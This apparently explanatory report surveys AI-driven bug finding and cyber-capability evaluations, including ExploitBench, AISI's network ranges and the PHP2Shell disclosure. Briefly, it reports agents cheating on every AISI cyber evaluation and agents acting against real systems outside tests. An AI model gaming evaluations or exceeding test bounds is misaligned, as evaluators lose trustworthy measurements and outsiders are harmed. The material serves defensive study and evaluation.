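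Race conditions are also difficult to find, because the program fails only if two operations overlap in a particular order. A post on Project Zero's blog notes that it is hard for a fuzzer to try all the interesting orders. Running the right input once may not be enough, since the same input can work a thousand times and then fail. An agent can sometimes infer the problem from the code, but it also has trouble producing a test that fails reliably.

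A fuzzer can expose some bugs that cause no crash by comparing the answers of two programs, such as two JavaScript engines. *Finding Bugs* (matklad, 2026) gives an example from a text-search library written in Rust. For one pattern, an old version of the library matched only the last letter of "zabb" instead of the whole word, without crashing. Another developer's general-purpose fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no correct answer to check against. A small fuzzer that matklad wrote for the purpose found the bug, after first finding a different one in the same version. But matklad already knew what to look for, and so describes the evidence as very weak.

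Many programs have no reference to check their behavior against. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behavior that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. A language model can sometimes infer these rules from names, comments and similar code. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

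### Searching for relatives of old bugs

*Agentic Fuzzing*, by Junyoung Park and Insu Yun of KAIST, is the most detailed public account of an agent that looks for logic bugs. Their system, AFuzz, uses Claude Opus 4.6 and takes old bug reports as seeds instead of files. Park and Yun collected 3,146 of these reports from V8's history.

Four agents handle each seed in turn. The first reads the old report and its fix to work out what went wrong. The second searches V8 for other places where the same mistake might occur and writes down a hypothesis for each. The third tries to confirm each hypothesis by writing and running tests, and the fourth reruns the successful tests and decides whether to accept them. AFuzz also records the places and hypotheses it has covered. If a new hypothesis concerns code within 20 lines of an earlier one, a smaller model checks whether the two are the same idea.

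One bug that AFuzz found shows what this adds. V8 contains several compilers, and Big Sleep had found that one of them stored a count of inputs in 16 bits, which can hold numbers only up to 65,535. A larger count wrapped around to a small one, and V8 could then access memory outside the intended area. Starting from that report, AFuzz found the same mistake in another compiler, where the code looked quite different. The first bug needed JavaScript with a huge number of variables, and the second needed WebAssembly, a separate low-level language that browsers also run. Mutating a test for the first bug would have been very unlikely to produce a test for the second, and a search for similar-looking code would probably have missed the second bug too.

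AFuzz processed roughly 750 seeds in about a month and found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people had already reported. When Park and Yun published their list, V8's developers had fixed 28 of the bugs, confirmed 2 more, and not yet confirmed or rejected the other 7. AFuzz also used V8's old bugs as seeds to test the engines of Firefox and Safari, where it found 19 bugs, including one duplicate.

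Most of these bugs are less serious than their number might suggest. Google paid rewards totaling $35,000 for four of the V8 bugs. Many of the others were departures from the JavaScript standard or wrong results on processors that few Chrome users have, such as RISC-V. Six occurred only with an experimental feature switched on. Still, fuzzers often miss these kinds of errors, and fixing them benefits users.

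At the study's average of about $19 per seed, 750 seeds would cost around $14,000, or about $385 for each new bug and $3,600 for each rewarded one. The full collection would cost about $60,000, and Park and Yun's budget covered less than a quarter of it. Choosing a varied set of seeds added to the cost because AFuzz first had to analyze every candidate, which cost $1,068 for 669 seeds.

Park and Yun worked hard to prevent false reports. V8 sometimes stops deliberately when it detects a problem, and an agent can mistake this for a successful attack. An agent may also write a test that works only with a security feature turned off. AFuzz's testing tool warns the agent in both cases, and a person can check the final report before sending it to Google. The published list contains only reports that Park and Yun counted as bugs, so it doesn't show how many false reports passed these checks.

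For comparison, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli on V8 for 72 hours. It covered 17.85% of the code and found no bugs. This is weak evidence against Fuzzilli, because Google had already run it on V8 for years and fixed the bugs it found, and because AFuzz had about ten times as long. Groß's count of 37 vulnerabilities shows that Fuzzilli still finds many when it tests new code.

AFuzz's four-agent design may not matter much. In a test on 100 seeds it found nine bugs, but a single agent that divided up the work for itself did about as well. This fits Anthropic's result with simple methods and suggests that much of AFuzz's success comes from the language model and the old bug reports.

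### Evidence from other projects

Zeek, a tool that monitors network traffic, had long used OSS-Fuzz and several sanitizers when its developers began scanning the code with OpenAI's models and taking other steps to find bugs. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that the project then published 74 security advisories within a few months. This total overstates what the models found on their own, because the advisories came from several efforts.

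The case of radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs, is easier to interpret. Its main developer, who writes as pancake, describes it in *Myths in R2Land* (2026). Pancake had fuzzed radare2 for years and had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI system found earlier in 2026. In October, pancake signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic and received 372 reports two weeks later. Each included a test that reproduced the problem and an AddressSanitizer crash log. Pancake could test every report and saw no false positives.

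AddressSanitizer can also catch these bugs during fuzzing, so the fuzzers probably missed them because they never ran the right code with the right input. A larger fuzzing effort with better harnesses might have found many of the same bugs, but radare2 is a hobby project with over a million lines of code and one maintainer, who may not have had time to write those harnesses. The scan took little more than filling in a form, which pancake had an AI agent do.

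## Measuring the cyber capability of AI systems

The bug counts for V8 and radare2 came from people checking software they maintain. Developers and governments also want to know what a model could do for an attacker, preferably before its release, and they can't find out by letting it attack real companies. They use controlled tests instead. Each test covers only part of what an attack may involve:

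| Task | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a known bug | The code and a description of the bug | An input that triggers that bug |
| Find a new bug | The code | An input that triggers a bug nobody described |
| Develop an exploit | The code, a known bug and often its fix | Control over the program, not just a crash |
| Attack a network | A starting point in a simulated network and a goal | Reaching the goal |

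A model can do well at one of these tasks and fail at the next. The description of a known bug indicates roughly where to look, and working that out is a large part of finding a new bug. Many crashes give an attacker no control. An exploit for one program still falls far short of a successful attack on a company, which requires completing many steps in sequence and recovering when some fail.

The order isn't strict, though. A badly run network may have openings that require no new exploit, so a model that is poor at developing exploits can sometimes still get through it.

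### Reproducing known bugs

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,507 tasks built from memory-safety bugs that OSS-Fuzz had found in 188 C and C++ projects. For each bug, OSS-Fuzz saves an input that causes the crash and keeps checking whether it still does. Once the input no longer causes the crash, the fix must be among the last day's changes. The researchers searched those changes for the one that stopped the crash, which gave them the code just before and just after the fix.

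GPT-4.1 then rewrote the developers' note on each fix as a short description of the bug. The researchers also used it to filter out notes that were too vague, and the filter was 96% precise in a manual check of 300 cases.

The agent receives the old code, the description and a running copy of the program. It can submit an input, look at the output and try again. It succeeds if a sanitizer stops the old version but not the fixed version on the same input. The test includes the fixed version because a large program may have other bugs, and a crash from one of those wouldn't show that the agent had reproduced the right one. As with R1-Fuzz's rewards, a computer can check the result.

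At launch, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result without extended reasoning, scoring 17.9% using the OpenHands agent framework. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22.0% with it. Models trained specifically for software engineering scored 2% or less. Most of the solved tasks needed only short inputs and few steps. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a study in which human experts took about five hours to reproduce a bug from a public report.

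Those scores date from 2025, and current models do far better. CyberGym is still in use, and the developers of Claude, Kimi and GLM have reported results on it when releasing new models. But a fuzzer found all of its bugs with a sanitizer, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that a model can find logic errors.

### Finding bugs that nobody described

CyberGym can also vary how much help the agent gets. At the easiest level, the agent sees the fix, like an attacker who studies a published fix before everyone has installed it. At the hardest level, the agent gets only the code and has to find a bug.

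Discovery is harder to grade because the code may contain bugs that the test's designers don't know about. Some of the agents' inputs in the main test also crashed the fixed version, so they counted as failures. Wang and colleagues examined such inputs and found 17 incomplete fixes and 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities. They then ran agents on 431 open-source projects without giving them any bug descriptions and found 25 more vulnerabilities.

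These discoveries are useful, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many bugs those projects contain. Groß's comparison of Big Sleep and Fuzzilli has the same limitation. It shows which tool found more bugs, but not what share of V8's bugs either tool found.

A test with known bugs avoids this problem but leaves out some real discoveries. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 known vulnerabilities in 139 projects to test the whole sequence of finding a bug, writing an input that triggers it and repairing the code. An agent that does well when given a description of a bug may still fail to find one here.

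### From a crash to control of the program

CyberGym's tasks end at the crash, roughly where exploit development begins. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work after the crash into stages that a computer can check separately. It uses 41 bugs in V8, all reported since 2024. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a bug against the version of V8 in use, so these tasks are difficult for human experts too.

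V8 confines its data to a sandbox, a region of memory that is meant to contain the damage if something goes wrong. A model that controls memory inside the sandbox has therefore done more than crash V8, but it has not yet taken over the program. ExploitBench has 16 goals in five tiers:

| Tier | What the model must demonstrate |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Its input runs the code that the fix changed |
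| Triggering | The old version fails in a way that the fixed version does not |
| Control inside the sandbox | It can read or change chosen memory within the sandbox |
| Control outside the sandbox | It can do the same elsewhere in the program's memory |
| Takeover | It decides what the processor runs next, and finally runs its own code |

The model gets the source code, a short description and the fix. To test control over memory, the grader typically hides a random number there and checks whether the model's program can retrieve it. The grader repeats this with new numbers and a different memory layout, so the model can't pass by reusing an old answer or printing that it succeeded.

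In May 2026, Lee and Brumley reported results for eight public models and for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available. The public models reached the relevant code for nearly every bug and often crashed V8, though rarely for bugs in its just-in-time compilers. Of these models, only GPT-5.5 got control outside the sandbox, and only for one bug. It used that bug to run its own code when it worked through OpenAI's command-line tool. Mythos Preview ran its own code using 18 of the 41 bugs.

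A test that stopped at the crash would have missed most of this difference. Other benchmarks stop at different points. ExploitGym covers complete exploits for ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, while *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) introduces a test that stops at five intermediate results in the Linux and Windows kernels. Two scores labeled "exploitation" may therefore measure quite different things.

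In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used ExploitBench to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports a score of 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) a month earlier.

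Kimi K3 didn't run its own code on any of the 41 bugs, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Its 32% score came entirely from the earlier stages and isn't the share of its exploits that worked. Even with 0 successes in 41, its true success rate on similar bugs could be as high as about 7%.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Models can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text they read and write.

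Long chains make reliability very important. If a model completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is

p³²

A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time finishes about one attempt in ten, and raising that rate to 98.9% lets it finish seven in ten. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry, but it helps explain how a modest improvement in per-step reliability can let a model finish most tasks where it used to get stuck.

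In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version succeeded in 6, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the newer version was better on this range. Two equally good models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of comparisons. However, the newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

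By July, UK AISI and CAISI had seen four publicly released closed-weight models complete The Last Ones, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, even though it had failed to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. It reached step 17 on average, so its nine failed attempts must have averaged about step 15.

The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. It has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers planted a route for the attacker. AISI then worked with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls and no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

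AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed. The times and costs below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
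| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The widely quoted time of 5 hours and 18 minutes comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost $50 and took about a third of the model's median time. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that AISI took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, not human attackers with AI ones.

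AISI was struck that the models treated the network as a research problem, forming and testing hypotheses and making their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in its cyber ranges before.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the result measures their capability rather than what they will do for an ordinary user. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they began as attackers who already had a foothold. The next version of the range will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and moving around inside.

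Zero Energy had automated security controls but no people watching for an intruder, so the test can't show whether the models would have escaped notice. Other evidence suggests that stealth may be a weak point. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that the model succeeded on 52% of evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On individual vulnerability research and exploitation tasks, Astra succeeded 100% of the time, up from 85% for Sol.

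Some other differences from a real company could make the range either easier or harder to attack. It is smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so it has fewer ways in but also less to navigate. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It thinks the models can probably do more than the range required, and that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

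This is a large advance, even with the head start. In April, the best model completed a weakly defended network with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts. By December, two models were reliably completing a better-protected network with no planted route, though AISI can't say precisely how much harder that network is.

### How far open-weight models lag

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban users or withdraw the model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run a private copy and remove its safeguards. The delay between a capability appearing in closed models and in open-weight ones therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

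AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models lag the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released from January to September 2025. AISI finds the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and compares their release dates. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the longer network ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

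The short tasks are stronger evidence than the ranges because there are many more of them. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the matches between models stayed the same when it raised the limit to 50 million and used all 96 of its tasks. But it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

This estimate may not hold for later models, because GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. Whether open models would match those jumps as quickly was still unknown.

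How far Kimi K3 appears to lag behind Mythos Preview depends heavily on the test used and on whether one successful attempt is enough. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, only three months after Mythos Preview first did. But it failed to run its own code on any of the ExploitBench bugs, while Mythos Preview had succeeded 18 times by May.

UK AISI and CAISI also place models on a common scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance if it were 400 points higher. Kimi K3's position on this scale is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' positions are based on a wider range of tests.

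### When models reach the top of a test

ExploitBench was hard at first, but within months it was nearly useless for comparing the best models. By July the strongest models completed exploits for about half of its bugs, and OpenAI reported a score of 100% when it released GPT-6 Astra. Once several models reach 100%, the benchmark can't measure the differences between them.

OpenAI therefore also used a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 42.4% on ExploitGym.

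The drop from 100% to 39.0% has at least two possible causes. The model may have seen descriptions, fixes or even exploits for the older bugs in its training data. The newer bugs may also be harder, since developers keep improving a program's defenses. Separating these causes would require testing old and new bugs of similar difficulty, which is hard to arrange. In either case, the 39.0% figure is more relevant for predicting what a model can do with a newly published bug.

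Wang and colleagues looked for the same problem in CyberGym, which includes 139 more recent bugs, and found no strong effect of training data. But the models they tested solved at most about a fifth of the tasks, so the result is weak evidence about later models that may have memorized more of their training data.

Zero Energy reached its limit even sooner. AISI had expected it to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use the range to compare models' time and cost, as it did with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but can no longer use it to measure how much harder a network would have to be to stop these models.

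### Tools, budgets and cheating

A model's score depends on the tools and computing budget it is given. GPT-5's CyberGym score almost tripled when the model could reason before acting, and GPT-5.5 completed its only ExploitBench exploit in OpenAI's own tool. AISI found that raising the usual computing limits changes agents' measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the best models appear to improve. A failure within a small budget is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

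The choice of limit on each model's attempt also affects a comparison. Lee and Brumley gave each model 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They argued that a limit on cost penalizes models with higher prices, and a limit on time penalizes models whose servers are slow that day. In ExploitGym, which allowed two hours, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. However, one model may do much more in a turn than another, and someone paying for an attack or a defense cares about money and time.

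They also tested coaching, in which the model gets feedback partway through. It helped some models and hurt others. On the whole, it could save time and money, but the weaker models didn't seem to fail because they lacked coaching.

Agents can also pass a test in ways its designers never intended. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating is one reason ExploitBench uses random numbers and runs each submission on copies of V8 that the agent can't alter. Without such protection, a high score may partly measure skill at exploiting the test.

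In 2026, agents in several organizations' cyber evaluations took unintended actions against real people and systems outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations. Before resuming them, AISI tightened control over internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen, and reconsidered the design of the tasks and simulated environments.

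These precautions seem clearly worthwhile, but they may make some tests less realistic. AISI had originally given agents internet access because real attackers have it. The models had no internet access in the Zero Energy test, which is another reason their performance may understate what they could do.

### Test results as safety thresholds

AI developers use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI has a policy called the Preparedness Framework, with a High and a Critical threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches Critical if it can do either of two things:

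- find unknown vulnerabilities and develop working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

Neither condition is defined by a benchmark score, so someone has to judge whether the scores show that a model meets them. ExploitBench gives the model the bug and its fix, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that the model meets the first condition, which requires finding new vulnerabilities. Zero Energy is more directly relevant to the second condition. AISI thinks its results support a Critical rating because the models devised and completed a new attack on a hardened network.

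It is less clear how well protected a target must be. Irregular also judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluations do not necessarily conflict, since Zero Energy had no active defenders and its configuration mistake gave the models a foothold. But they show how much the rating depends on what counts as "hardened".

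OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical. This is a lower standard of proof than showing that a model has the capability. It is sensible for a safety policy because a test can easily miss what a model can do. A saturated test therefore does little to help a developer show that its model is below a threshold. OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical outright, and released it with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader access.

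The safeguards also need to be tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined user can try more than once, so the company also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Monitoring and account limits depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint UK and US tests.

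## Triage, patching and defensive use

A vulnerability report doesn't protect users until they install a fix. OpenAI lists the full sequence as discovery, validation, severity review, disclosure, patch development, testing and deployment, in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). AI has sped up some of these steps far more than others. Models have made discovery much easier, so reports now pile up at the later steps.

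### From a crash to an installed fix

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026), by team member Daubois, gives an unusually open account of what happens after a report arrives.

To reproduce a bug, the team first runs the reporter's test on standard builds with sanitizers, on Linux, macOS and Windows, because a crash that appears only on one custom build may not affect any real website. It also uses Daybreak Red, an OpenAI service restricted to approved defenders, to trace the test through PHP's code and check whether the claimed damage is possible. A person still tries to reproduce every bug before the team answers the reporter.

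The next step is to remove duplicate reports. Google's ClusterFuzz does this by comparing crash signatures, but this let many duplicates through in V8. A language model can read two reports and suggest that they describe the same mistake in different ways. The PHP team also uses Daybreak Red for this.

A bug's severity depends on which input an attacker controls, what kind of application the bug affects, and what the attacker gains. According to Daubois, reporters gloss over this more than anything else. Severity is hard to work out from code alone because it depends on how people use the software. For PHP, a person sets the severity of every bug.

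The project must then arrange disclosure, which usually means keeping the bug secret until a fix is ready and assigning it a CVE number. Many open-source projects get these numbers through GitHub, where some reviews now take weeks. PHP has issued its own since 2019, so it doesn't have to wait for GitHub.

Models can also write patches. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes using them to find and fix critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. But a patch that stops one crash may leave the underlying mistake in place or break something else, so maintainers still review and test it. Distributors then package the new version and administrators install it, often on servers the maintainers don't know about.

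The slowest step limits how many bugs get fixed. If a scanner finds 50 real bugs a week and the maintainers can fix 10, the backlog grows by 40 a week. Doubling the scanner's speed would make it grow by 90 a week, and the maintainers would still fix only 10.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is the main controlled test of automating both bug finding and patching. The organizers planted bugs in real open-source projects written in C and Java. In the final, seven teams' systems had to find the bugs, trigger them and write patches without human help. A successful patch had to stop the crash and leave the program working.

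DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted bugs, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real bugs and supplied patches for 11. The average cost per task was about $152, which covers computing but not the years the teams spent building their systems.

These totals combine all seven systems, so a project that ran just one would probably have found fewer bugs. Planted bugs may also be easier to repair than old ones, because they are recent mistakes in code that used to work, while other software may have come to depend on the behavior behind an old bug. The result is still strong for 2025, particularly for the real bugs.

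The teams published their systems as open source, but outsiders could hardly use them because each depended on the contest's cloud setup. In 2026, members of Team Atlanta released OSS-CRS, a framework that lets people run such systems on their own machines. They ported their winning system to it and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight OSS-Fuzz projects. Newer tools, including Gondar, also use some of the contest's techniques.

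### Browsers and government code

Companies and governments now use AI on their own code, though their figures are harder to interpret than contest results. According to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026), Google's Chrome team has reported a huge rise in bug fixes in 2026 and attributes it to bugs found by AI. The most precise count for one part of Chrome is still the 45 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep found in V8 in six months.

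Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. OpenSSF calls web browsers "something of a worst case" because they contain an enormous amount of code that handles untrusted data, but it expects other projects to need far more fixes too.

The UK government tried AI scanning on the public code of nine departments. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) describes weekly events where staff got access to leading models and built their own tools. They recorded 407 findings, including ways to bypass a login and run code remotely. The departments fixed every critical or high-risk weakness that they judged exploitable, and found no sign that anyone had attacked them.

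The models cost £13,000 in total, or about £32 per finding. These figures exclude staff time, which was probably the larger expense. The findings also include problems that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways.

One team ran conventional scanners first, then had a model combine the findings into possible attacks. Another built a pipeline of six agents, each of which challenged the previous agent's work. The organizers concluded that many near-frontier models scan code about equally well when the task is narrow and the surrounding process is good. They also found that agents produced candidate findings faster than people could check them, so careful scoping and automatic filtering were very important.

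### Bad reports, then too many good ones

Volunteers maintain much of the software that these tools scan, and curl is the best-known case. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, paid rewards for security bugs for several years. In 2025, fewer than one in twenty reports described a real vulnerability, and many were written by AI and confidently described bugs that did not exist. Stenberg ended the rewards in January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending such reports.

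By that spring, he said that far fewer reports were nonsense and many were very good, but they came so quickly that he was spending hours a day on them. A good report can create more work than a bad one because the maintainer has to write, test and release a fix. Radare2's developer had the same problem when 372 apparently valid reports arrived at once.

Between July 1 and mid-October 2026, the PHP team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not reproduce or did not describe a vulnerability, or about seven for each CVE. It still had a backlog. Daubois notes that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug. Reporters who use AI and skip that check therefore shift the work to maintainers. The PHP team accepts AI-written reports but asks people to reproduce the bug first and keep the report short.

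Some programs now pay experts to check AI findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) introduces a scheme, built with the security company Trail of Bits, in which security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them, and also help write the fixes. This seems a better use of money than more scanning, at least for projects that already have a backlog.

### What the OpenSSF guide recommends

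In October 2026, OpenSSF released a free guide for developers on finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. It avoids product-specific advice because products change quickly. It recommends starting with something simple, such as a short prompt that asks a reasonably good model to find a vulnerability and hints at where to look, rather than waiting for access to the strongest models.

The guide advises finding possible bugs and confirming them in separate steps. OpenSSF warns that an agent doing both often dismisses real vulnerabilities it has found. The guide also advises developers to repeat the search, preferably with several methods, until new runs stop producing anything useful.

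OpenSSF is most cautious about AI-generated patches. It warns that AI often fixes the symptom instead of the cause, breaks neighboring features or introduces subtle new security problems. Every patch should therefore pass automated tests and human review. The guide also recommends running the AI in an isolated environment, with human approval for risky actions and a way to shut it off.

After fixing a bug, developers should add something that will catch it if it returns, such as a test, a code-scanner rule or a fuzzing harness. Fuzzers suit this role even in projects where agents find most new bugs, because they can run the same check on every later version using few resources, and their results don't depend on a model's judgment.

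### Two flaws in PHP

The clearest example of how these steps fit together, and how they can fail, is PHP2Shell, a pair of critical vulnerabilities that PHP fixed in October 2026. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. Both were memory-safety bugs. In one, a request that hit PHP's memory limit at a particular moment left behind partly prepared data, which PHP later treated as valid. The other was a use-after-free, in which one request could use memory that had belonged to an earlier one.

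A human developer first saw early signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing a bug from an outside audit, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody found a practical attack. The security team worked on several fixes, but each risked breaking existing software, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled repeatedly, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

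On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif, which was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, reported a working attack with the same cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day. The security company Wiz reported another route on August 24. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers made the discovery partly with an OpenAI model.

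AI's main contribution to fixing the memory-limit flaw seems to have been proving that a suspected problem was dangerous. This settled the question of severity, which had long delayed the fix. PHP's developers made the fix their top priority and eventually worked through weekends and around the clock, but it still took ten weeks.

Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, explains that the companies involved kept the flaws secret because AI models can produce exploits quickly once details are public. PHP gave distributors the patch in advance and planned a joint release for October 22.

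The plan failed on October 20, two days before the scheduled patch, when a user of the forum Hacker News posted the two CVE numbers and said the flaws affected versions going back to PHP 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Copies kept circulating after Calif deleted the video, and the foundation believes they helped other people develop attacks.

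PHP moved the release forward by a day but could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged. Early on October 21, the distributor Chainguard released its own version containing the fix, so attackers could study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Chainguard did not respond to questions about this.

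Hundreds of websites went offline that day as a precaution, including some Wikipedia services. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes even careful operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had taken effect.

### How fast the attacks came

Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, three days before the public leak and four days before the fix. The attacker had either found the flaws independently or learned of them some other way.

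CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) has the best hour-by-hour figures. CrowdSec, which sells a firewall that blocks suspicious web requests, turned the leaked details into a blocking rule on the morning of October 21. The firewall stopped its first exploit attempt at 10:37 UTC and had blocked 18 addresses by the time PHP released the fix at 14:00.

| Period (UTC) | New addresses blocked | Roughly per hour |
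|---|---|---|
| October 21, 10:37 to 16:25 | 72 | 12 |
| October 21, 16:25 to October 22, 10:00 | 238 | 14 |
| October 22, 10:00 to 15:00 | 405 | 81 |
| October 22, 15:00 to October 25 | 446 | 6 |

The peak began 20 hours after the release. Most of those 405 addresses had attacked a different flaw in the previous 90 days, so CrowdSec thinks a single operator had switched an existing fleet of machines to attacking PHP.

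Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, but most of it looks like probing. Half of the addresses CrowdSec saw sent only one request in five days, and known attacks on these flaws need several requests to the same server. The public exploits did not work reliably on an ordinary PHP installation.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed exploitation of the PHP2Shell flaws on October 26, though its extent was still unclear (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). CISA gave federal agencies until that Thursday to respond (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). Corvin (2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government.

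The October fix was also incomplete, and a gap in it caused one of seven more critical vulnerabilities that PHP patched on November 19 (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). People had written or reviewed every PHP patch, so incomplete fixes are not only a problem with AI.

Calif used OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model to find a series of vulnerabilities in Java and reported them in October to Oracle, which maintains Java. Oracle released a critical update in November. TechSpot's *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (2026) describes how Calif coordinated with agencies in five countries while Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft helped with the fixes. About 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java, often deep inside older systems, so installing the update could take much longer than writing it.

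### Can a patch help attackers?

Attackers can learn where a bug was from its fix, by reading the changed lines in open-source software or comparing the old and new programs in other software. In 2008, David Brumley and colleagues showed that much of this could be automated. They compared five Microsoft programs with their patched versions and used a constraint solver to generate inputs that exploited the bugs the patches had fixed, often within minutes.

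Language models have made the problem worse. ExploitBench gives models each bug's fix, much as an attacker would have it after an open-source release, and GPT-6 Astra reached a perfect score. Its much lower score on newer bugs suggests that models can't always turn a patch into a working exploit, but they can do so often enough to matter.

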